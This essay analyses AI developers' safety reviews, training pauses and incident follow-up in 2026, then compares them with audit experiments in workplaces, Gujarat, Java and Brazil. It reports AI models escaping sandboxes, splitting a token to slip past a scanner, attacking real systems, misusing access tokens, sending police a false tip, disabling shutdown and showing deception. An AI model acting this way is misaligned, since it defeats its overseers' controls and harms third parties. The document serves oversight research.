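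A formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in the job within five days. Directors who delay an important model have reason to expect similar pressure, although that dispute was not about a particular release.

#### Vetoes over training

The power to delay releases cannot prevent a model from causing harm during training, as OpenAI's did in July. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make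 them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

A safety case has to cover how the developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, as 卜 explains. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI includes this in performance reviews. The company also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the argument.

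This gives the head of safety more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over releases. How much more depends on how independently the leaders judge. Suppose each of three leaders would block a dangerous run half the time and a safe run 5 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them will block 88 per cent of the dangerous runs and 14 per cent of the safe ones. If the other two always follow the chief scientist, the figures stay at 50 and 5 per cent. All three read the same document and work for the same company, so the real figures are probably somewhere in between. The written dissent helps because it gives them something to read besides the training team's argument.

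OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the safety case part of a sequence of reviews. A model begins in research, where OpenAI contains it in an environment without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It needs a review before employees can use it, and another before the public can. Each review lets someone say no while few people are exposed to the model. Objections are probably easier to act on at the earlier reviews, because by the last one the company will have spent a lot on the model and may have planned a launch date.

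OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, offers less protection at the research stage. It applies its risk processes to models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. The rules for training are therefore largely ones that OpenAI has set for itself and can change.

#### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic also left the decision with its executives, at least under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. They did not need the trust's consent. OpenAI's committee has more formal power than the trust because it can delay a release.

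On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its report were followed. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents this as an open split over how to manage safety risks, with both companies preparing to go public.

This is not a clean comparison of the two companies' reviewers, because OpenAI's containment had plainly failed and its models had just attacked another company. Both companies have much the same principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that developers' policies share, a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Who judges that the safeguards are ready remains an open question, and at both companies it is mainly the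 executives who want to continue.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI stopped its own work several times in 2026, with different causes each time.

| What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Internal use of a new model for long tasks, before 20 July | Staff saw the model getting around its safeguards |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models, for two weeks by 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and an assessment of Astra's hacking abilities |
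| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |

The August pause was broad but not total. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Many Astra jobs were still on hold when the two-week pause in reinforcement learning ended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the new security requirements brought great cost and delays to its research.

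The attack alone would explain much of this. After a public disaster, regulators, customers and investors all want a response, so even a company that ignores its reviewers would probably pause. Suppose such a company would pause 80 per cent of the time, and one that listens to its reviewers 95 per cent. A pause is then only 1.2 times as likely at the company that listens, so it is very weak evidence that reviewers have real influence. If only insiders know about the problem, the chances might be 10 and 60 per cent, and a pause would be six times as likely at the company that listens. These percentages are guesses, but the gap between the two cases is surely large.

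Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives a second reason for the August changes, OpenAI's internal finding about Astra's hacking abilities. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so OpenAI was obliged to act on the assessors' finding. It acted on preliminary evidence, and by 1 September further tests had led it to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports. This would have been a good test of whether the rule works if the attack had not also given OpenAI a reason to make the changes. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which reason was decisive.

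The pause before 20 July is better evidence, because OpenAI had not yet publicly connected its models with the attack. Employees were using a new model that could work on its own for long periods. In one case it took a series of steps to get past a security scanner and stated that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like this and rebuilt the monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions.

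Before restoring staff access to the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was an unsuccessful attempt to access other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which someone outside the project might have rated as more serious. The people who lift a pause have as much power as those who impose it, and in this case OpenAI both ran the test and judged the results.

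The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. At the time of the GPT-4o update, tests for deception did not normally block a launch at OpenAI. Seventeen months later, such tests helped stop one, which suggests that the company kept at least part of its promise.

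The decision came during the September pause, though, when OpenAI was under close scrutiny and another failure would have been especially damaging. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A short delay would be expected if the review worked and the later model passed the tests that the earlier one failed, but also if OpenAI lowered the standard or trained the model to pass those particular tests.

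In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt, but wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond the tests that revealed the fault, and independent oversight instead of a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debates such decisions, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Car buyers, however, can rely on regulators and courts to punish a carmaker that knowingly sells one.

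In all four stops, someone at OpenAI asked for a stop and the company approved it. To judge how much power its reviewers have, we would also need to know about the requests it refused. GPT-4o is a partial example, which OpenAI chose to describe after users had noticed the problem, and the Tumbler Ridge case became public only after people had died. OpenAI could publish each year how many stops reviewers requested, how many went ahead, and who refused the others and why. Four stops out of five requests would suggest that reviewers have far more power than four out of twenty would, and OpenAI's announcements so far are consistent with either.

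## Turning findings into lasting changes

A pause keeps a fault from doing harm while people investigate, but the fault will still be there when work resumes unless someone has corrected it. Quality managers treat correction as a cycle in which they state the fault and its cause, assign an owner and a deadline, choose a change, test it, and check again later.

For the chatbot that quoted an expired refund policy, "It gave wrong refund advice" is too vague to act on. A usable statement would be that in the first week of March it told 14 customers they had 60 days to return goods, although the limit had changed to 30 days in January. The cause was an old policy document left among its sources because nobody had the job of removing old documents. People fix what the statement describes, so a narrow statement leads to a narrow fix. In July, OpenAI's responders closed the holes in Artifactory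 without addressing what led the agents to seek a message board.

The owner should be one person with the power to make the change, in this case whoever controls the chatbot's sources. The deadline should depend on how fast the harm adds up. If the chatbot gives 14 customers a week a wrong answer, waiting 13 weeks for a quarterly review means about 180 more wrong answers.

Deleting the document would fix the chatbot's answers about this policy. Giving every document an expiry date, after which the chatbot can't retrieve it, would also cover the next policy change, but staff would have to renew documents that are still valid. To test the change, someone asks the chatbot the customers' original questions in several wordings, along with some questions whose answers should have stayed the same, since a fix can break other answers.

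How long to keep watching depends on how often the fault used to appear. If it appeared at random r times a month, the chance of seeing nothing for t months, even though the change did nothing, is

P(quiet) = e^(−rt)

If a fault occurred once a month on average, there is a 37 per cent chance of a month without it even if the fix failed, and a 5 per cent chance of three such months in a row. It therefore takes about three times the usual interval between faults to be reasonably sure that the fix worked. For a fault that occurs once a year, that means watching for three years, and an organisation that can't wait that long has to provoke the fault deliberately.

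### Why a block outlasts a reminder

After patients died from injections of concentrated potassium chloride, many hospitals took the vials off the wards. A memo would have worked only if every nurse remembered it on every shift. Training also loses its effect as staff leave. If a fifth leave each year, only about half of the people who attended a session are still there three years later.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs used this reasoning to rank actions by strength, and the National Patient Safety Foundation included the ranking in *RCA²*, its 2015 guide to root cause analysis. The ranking predates AI agents, so the last column here extends it to them.

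| Strength | Hospital example | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Taking a dangerous drug off the ward | Removing network access |
| Intermediate | A checklist, or more staff | A monitor that can pause a session |
| Weaker | A memo, a warning label or a training session | A new line in the agent's instructions |

Hospital investigations seldom lead to strong actions. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?*, rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 Australian investigations. They classed 8 per cent as strong and 48 per cent as weak, and 72 per cent of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis*, reviewed eight years of investigations at an American teaching hospital. Training was the most common solution, at 20 per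 cent, and several types of event kept happening despite repeated investigations.

This is weaker evidence for the ranking than it may look. Neither study compared similar faults that had received strong and weak actions, and the events that recurred may simply have been the hardest to prevent. The ranking rests mostly on what engineers know about human error. (Trials of feedback to professionals, which the next section covers, test more directly what telling people achieves.)

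OpenAI found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, which is some direct evidence that reminders to AI agents wear off. But a model can also get around a technical block, and people can grant exceptions to one until little of it is left. A block lasts longest if it removes something nobody needs, because then nobody asks for an exception.

### Where a finding can lead

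A finding about an AI system can change several things besides the system's permissions.

| What changes | What this can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Harmful actions the system never needs to take | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
| Alert thresholds | Known misbehaviour that the monitor rates too low | Misbehaviour the monitor doesn't look for |
| Evaluations | Failure to notice the same fault in the next model | The fault in the current model |
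| Training data | A tendency behind many separate faults | Copies of the old model, and situations unlike the training |
| Release criteria | The release of a model with a known fault | Harm during training, and faults nobody measures |

Changes to training have the widest effect and are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes one from February. While training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a version that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the training environments (the practice tasks and their scoring) before continuing.

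By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April the company froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new review before anyone could train on it again. This rule is a kind of technical block, because an uncertified environment stays out of use even if no one remembers why it was removed.

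Anthropic says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A more sensitive detector would not have helped in these cases, because the detector had already flagged the environments.

A model that loses reward in training whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier that monitors its training environments to avoid encouraging this. Similarly, if developers train a model on the same past incidents they use to evaluate it, a good score may show only that the model has learned those cases.

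### OpenAI's long-running model

Some time before 20 July, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model, and the pause led to several of these kinds of changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what staff had seen.

In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

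In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised both halves and rejoined them while the program ran.

| What staff found | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that the existing evaluations had missed | New evaluations built from the incidents |
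| Steps that looked acceptable one at a time but not together | A monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it |
| Instructions forgotten during long runs | Training in remembering them |

OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect a session and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It then restored limited access.

None of these changes strengthened the sandbox, although the model had escaped it in only an hour. OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems only in August, as eWeek reported. Its models had already broken into Hugging Face by then.

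The monitor suits the token case, but when it pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the model can continue. Users know best what they asked for, but they are also waiting for the result, which may give them a reason to let the model continue.

OpenAI gives no figures for the replay test of the new safeguards, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in every replay. OpenAI reports that no serious circumvention occurred in the several weeks after it began restoring access. That is reassuring if such incidents had been happening weekly, but unremarkable if they had been happening every month or two. The company has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt people less often, and each adjustment is a reason to rerun the replays.

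During roughly those weeks, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. OpenAI had fixed the problem in everyday internal use, where staff had found it. Anthropic had a similar gap. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents since the spring, but wrote in August that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

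Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on fetching web pages.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia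 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), those instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. A stricter rule on notifying the victims of an incident could therefore have shortened the delay, which police called "unacceptable", by at most nine or ten days. The rest passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic's call, and that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The harm stayed small because of a spam filter that Anthropic had nothing to do with.

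In August, after earlier incidents, Anthropic had searched its evaluation transcripts for escapes and misconfigured sandboxes in unreleased models. Haiku 4.5 was already released and was using web access that Anthropic had given it, so that search would not have covered it. Until then, the company had reviewed only a sample of transcripts after most evaluations. If the sample is a tenth of the total, a one-off incident has a 90 per cent chance of not being reviewed.

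Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations instead of making the obvious repair, which was to add forms to the list of forbidden actions. That addition would have been a reminder, and it would have covered only the gap Anthropic now knew about. Switching off access also covers whatever else the list leaves out. As a result, Anthropic has had to move some public evaluations offline and stop running others.

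Some cases in the report came from internal use, so cutting off evaluations would not have prevented them. During a researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic is moving agents like that one to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment, and is also changing its training.

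The suspension will last only until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Monitoring, a weaker control, will then replace it. Much depends on what counts as "reliably". Anthropic's tools blocked all of the described cases in tests, but Anthropic knew those cases when it built the tools. Even if the tools had blocked 20 out of 20 new cases, that result would be consistent with missing one in seven in future.

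### Closure and recurrence

Organisations usually measure follow-up with three figures. The closure rate is the share of recorded findings that someone has marked as dealt with. Time to closure is the number of days from recording a finding to closing it. The recurrence rate is the share of closed findings whose fault came back within a set period, such as six months.

The first two can improve while the actual situation gets worse. In this invented example, managers respond to a poor first year by demanding that staff close 90 per cent of findings. Staff meet the target by sending reminders, which takes less time than changing the software.

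| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Findings recorded | 40 | 40 |
| Findings closed | 20 | 36 |
| Closure rate | 50% | 90% |
| Median time to closure | 60 days | 15 days |
| Faults that came back within six months | 2 | 24 |
| Recurrence rate | 10% | 67% |
| Faults that stayed fixed | 18 | 12 |

The share of findings that stay fixed is

closure rate × (1 − recurrence rate)

which falls from 45 to 30 per cent. A report showing only the closure rate and the time to closure would present the second year as a great success. A recurring fault can even raise the closure rate. If it comes back every month and staff close it with a reminder each time, it adds 12 closed findings a year.

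Average time to closure can also mislead, because it leaves out findings that are still open. A team that closes easy findings within a week and never touches the hard ones will report an average of less than a week. Publishing the age of the oldest open findings as well helps reveal this backlog.

The recurrence rate is harder to collect because somebody has to recognise the old fault in a new report. If staff file the second occurrence under a new number and in different words, the recorded rate will be zero even though the fault came back. The person who closed the finding has little reason to look for a recurrence, so someone else should do the later check.

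### How public auditors follow up

Public audit offices have kept records of this kind for decades. GAO, which audits US federal programmes, lists its recommendations in a public database and marks each as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. An agency has 180 days after a report to tell Congress what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. In their annual budget requests, agencies also have to list recommendations that have been open for more than a year. GAO can't order agencies to act, so it relies on this publicity and on Congress.

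By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 72 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made about duplication and overlap since 2011. That figure combines 15-year-old recommendations with very recent ones, so GAO's main performance measure is instead the share of recommendations implemented within four years. That share has been between 70 and 80 per cent in recent years. GAO chose four years because agencies seldom implement a recommendation after that.

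An AI company that published a figure like this would tell outsiders far more than any does now. But the rate counts a recommendation to update a manual the same as one to rebuild a payment system. Auditors can also raise the rate by asking for less, and agencies find it easier to write a plan than to carry it out. Most importantly, GAO closes a recommendation when the agency has done what GAO asked, which doesn't guarantee that the problem is fixed.

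GAO tracks the problems themselves on a separate High-Risk List, which it started in 1990. To get off the list, an agency needs committed leadership, enough people and money, a plan, monitoring, and demonstrated progress. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, has been on the list from the beginning, although the government has since implemented many recommendations about it.

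### Looking for root causes

A company that misunderstands why a model misbehaved may close the finding and then see the same fault elsewhere. On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, METR set out how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. It wants developers to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, with outsiders leading or at least reviewing the work.

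The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions investigators would try to answer. They would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

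Closer investigation sometimes completely changes the explanation for a model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, even after being told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions specified which took priority. A developer who had accepted the first explanation might have spent months trying to train away a self-preservation drive that the models didn't have.

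The usual objection to root cause analysis is that most accidents have several interacting causes. Peerally and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* that the name itself encourages hospitals to look for just one. Investigators can always ask "why" again, and they tend to stop at a cause that somebody is willing to fix.

Anthropic's account of the three incidents it reported on 30 July fits this objection well. Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left internet access open, the instructions said the models had none, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic also blames the models, which were willing to do harm to finish a task and seem to have explained away evidence that the systems were real.

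Reducing any of these causes would have helped, so nobody has to decide which one is the root cause. Suppose a tester leaves the internet open in one run out of 50, and the model attacks a real system in one out of 100 such runs. An attack then happens in one run out of 5,000. If the two rates are independent, making either cause ten times rarer reduces this to one in 50,000, and doing both reduces it to one in 500,000.

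But how much each cause matters depends on the case. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Checking the setup for mistakes would not have helped, because the institute had given the model that access on purpose, but changing the model or monitoring it might have. This is the best argument for METR's deeper investigations, even if "root cause" is the wrong name for what they find.

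Anthropic tested one possible cause of the summer's incidents by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat, then putting it in simulations that drew on those incidents. The model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not go as far. So training that rewards cheating can produce such behaviour, at least in simulations. The experiment can't show that it did so in the real incidents, and Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause.

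METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. A developer can't leave a dangerous system running in the meantime, so it has to start with controls that work whatever the cause, such as cutting off the network, and address training once it knows more. Anthropic did roughly this in October, when it switched off live internet access and warned that further analysis might change its view of the cases.

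## Evidence from inspections and audits in other fields

When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a system after a review, nobody can observe what the company would have done without the review. Researchers in other fields have addressed this problem by randomly selecting whom inspectors visit. If the inspected and uninspected groups were alike beforehand, a later difference between them is probably an effect of the inspections.

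California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen for these inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs (Levine 2012, testimony to Congress in June). The study found no damage to jobs, wages, sales or firms' survival.

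An employer who has just met an inspector might simply report fewer injuries. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would reduce the number of injuries more than the cost. The opposite happened, and the average injury became about 19 per cent cheaper. (The fall in costs is probably the less certain of the two figures, because a few severe injuries can make up much of the total.)

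The comparison varied only whether an inspector came, so it can't show whether employers responded to the advice, a fine or the prospect of another visit. Experiments in India and Indonesia provide more evidence about why review works because they changed particular features of it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

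Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes came as a package:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
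- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings closely.

The other plants kept the old system, and their audits were a clear case of audit washing. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at some of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of them met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

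Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. The new arrangement reduced this by 23 readings per 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 31). Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. So the false reports under the old system came largely from the incentives. Replacing the auditors with more honest people would have been unnecessary, and it probably would not have been enough.

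The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.40, so the size of this effect is much less certain than the improvement in reporting. Much of the effect also comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

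Because the four changes began at the same time, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. The bonus probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but this comparison over time has no random control. The repeat visits covered only a fifth of readings but would still deter most habitual cheats. If each visit has a separate one in five chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one repeated by the engineers (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

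### Expecting an audit

Someone who is tempted to steal, or to skip a safety test, can compare the gain with the penalty they expect:

expected penalty = a × d × F

Here a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit produces evidence that somebody acts on, and F is what the person then loses.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were each about to surface a road with government money. Before building began, 283 of the villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine the project. The rest kept the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent.

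To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the resulting cost estimate with the village's accounts. Some sand and rock are lost even when a road is built honestly, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure the normal loss.

In the ordinary villages, about 29 per cent of spending on the roads and their culverts and walls was missing, compared with 20 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The difference was 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 18. For the roads alone, the difference was 8.5 points and narrowly missed statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data reduced it to 4.8. The audits probably reduced theft, but the effect could be quite small.

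Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from warning villages that they would be audited. One village in each audited subdistrict also had an audit during construction, and these villages did no better than those still waiting for theirs. Each audit cost about $335 and, by Olken's central estimate, prevented about $470 of theft.

Making an audit certain multiplied its probability, a, by 25 but reduced the missing money by only about a third. The formula suggests this was because the audits carried little threat of legal punishment. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but usually a procedural fault, such as a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger, which would not prove theft in court. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main threat was that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

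Suppose an audit has a one in ten chance of exposing a corrupt official, who would then lose the equivalent of $5,000. The expected penalty is $20 when the chance of an audit is 4 per cent and $500 when an audit is certain. A $500 expected penalty is enough to prevent a theft of $400 but not one of $1,000. Once an audit is certain, any further deterrence has to come from better evidence or a heavier penalty. The result from villages whose heads faced an election within two years is consistent with this: when an audit was coming, only about 6 per cent of their spending was missing.

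People respond to how likely they think an audit is, which may differ from the actual likelihood. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses 983 audits from 2006 to 2013 to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities (interval 2 to 13 per cent).

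Municipalities that had already been audited were as likely to be drawn in the lottery as those that had not, so Avis and colleagues suggest that going through an audit made mayors take the risk of another more seriously. News of audits in neighbouring municipalities had a similar effect. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent where there was a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect where there were no local media.

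An audit raised the likelihood of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20 per cent, and by 35 per cent in places with their own judicial district. In the researchers' model of mayors' behaviour, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but the larger effect in places with a judicial district is more direct evidence that findings matter more when somebody nearby can act on them.

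### Problems that moved or stayed

Some of the corruption in Java may have changed form. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road (interval 2 to 26). Only 30 per cent of surveyed households had such work. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Project heads may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but then well-connected villagers should also have got more of the work, and they did not clearly do so.

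Avis and colleagues looked for similar displacement in Brazil and found none. Mayors who had been audited did not switch between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or move spending to sectors with less corruption. But these counts include only the corruption that auditors found, so some mayors may have become better at hiding it.

The Brazilian audits had no clear effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine or incomplete forms. The estimate is a fall of 2 per cent, but the interval runs from an 11 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise, so an effect as large as the one on corruption is still possible. A smaller effect on mismanagement would make sense, though, because a mayor can stop stealing more easily than he or she can make staff competent.

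With more honest audits in Gujarat, the share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit.

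About three in ten plants filed no audit, whether under the old system or the new one. The most polluting plants seem to have been especially likely not to file, so a regulator who read only the audit reports would have missed some of the worst pollution.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages, his team sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. Villagers brought up corruption slightly more often, but missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The invitations seem to have reduced the theft of wages, which workers had a personal reason to prevent, but not the theft of materials, which made up most of the cost.

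Other villages also received anonymous comment forms. When schools sent the forms home with pupils, they appear to have reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the analysis. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the forms had no effect and the comments were more favourable. The heads probably gave the forms to their friends. A company could bias a review of its AI in the same way by choosing which users or employees the auditor interviews.

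### Feedback without a penalty

In audit and feedback, health services measure how well doctors follow recommended practice and send them the results. This is common, and it usually works by informing people rather than threatening them. The 2026 edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most concerned doctors, and most of the targets were prescriptions or tests.

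In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. Doctors who had given the recommended treatment to 60 patients in 100, for example, would now give it to about 63. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the measured practices did not improve or got worse. The average was higher, at 6.2 points (interval 4.1 to 8.2), because it gives more weight to larger trials and some effects were large. Cochrane rates this evidence as moderately certain, and 39 per cent of the trials had a high risk of bias.

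These results support the low ranking that hospital safety guides give to memos and training, since telling people about a problem usually changes their behaviour only a little. How the feedback is given also matters. The effects were larger when:

- the figures described one person's work instead of a whole team's
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark
- a respected colleague delivered the results
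- the recipient got a specific plan for improvement

A comparison with the average colleague made no clear difference, perhaps because it reassures everyone above average. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support showing people how their peers perform and pointing out which problems to deal with first.

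Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. People may stop reading a monthly report, or researchers may have repeated the feedback where habits were hard to change.

### Penalty, independence, repetition and feedback

The five bodies of evidence differ in almost every feature that might make review effective.

| Review | Possible penalty | Who chose the reviewer | Repetition | Who received the findings |
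|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | Fines | State agency | One random inspection | Employer |
| Gujarat factories | Closure or loss of power | Researchers, at random | Three visits a year for two years | Factory and regulator |
| Java roads | Public shame, rarely prosecution | Central government | One audit, or two in some villages | Officials and a village meeting |
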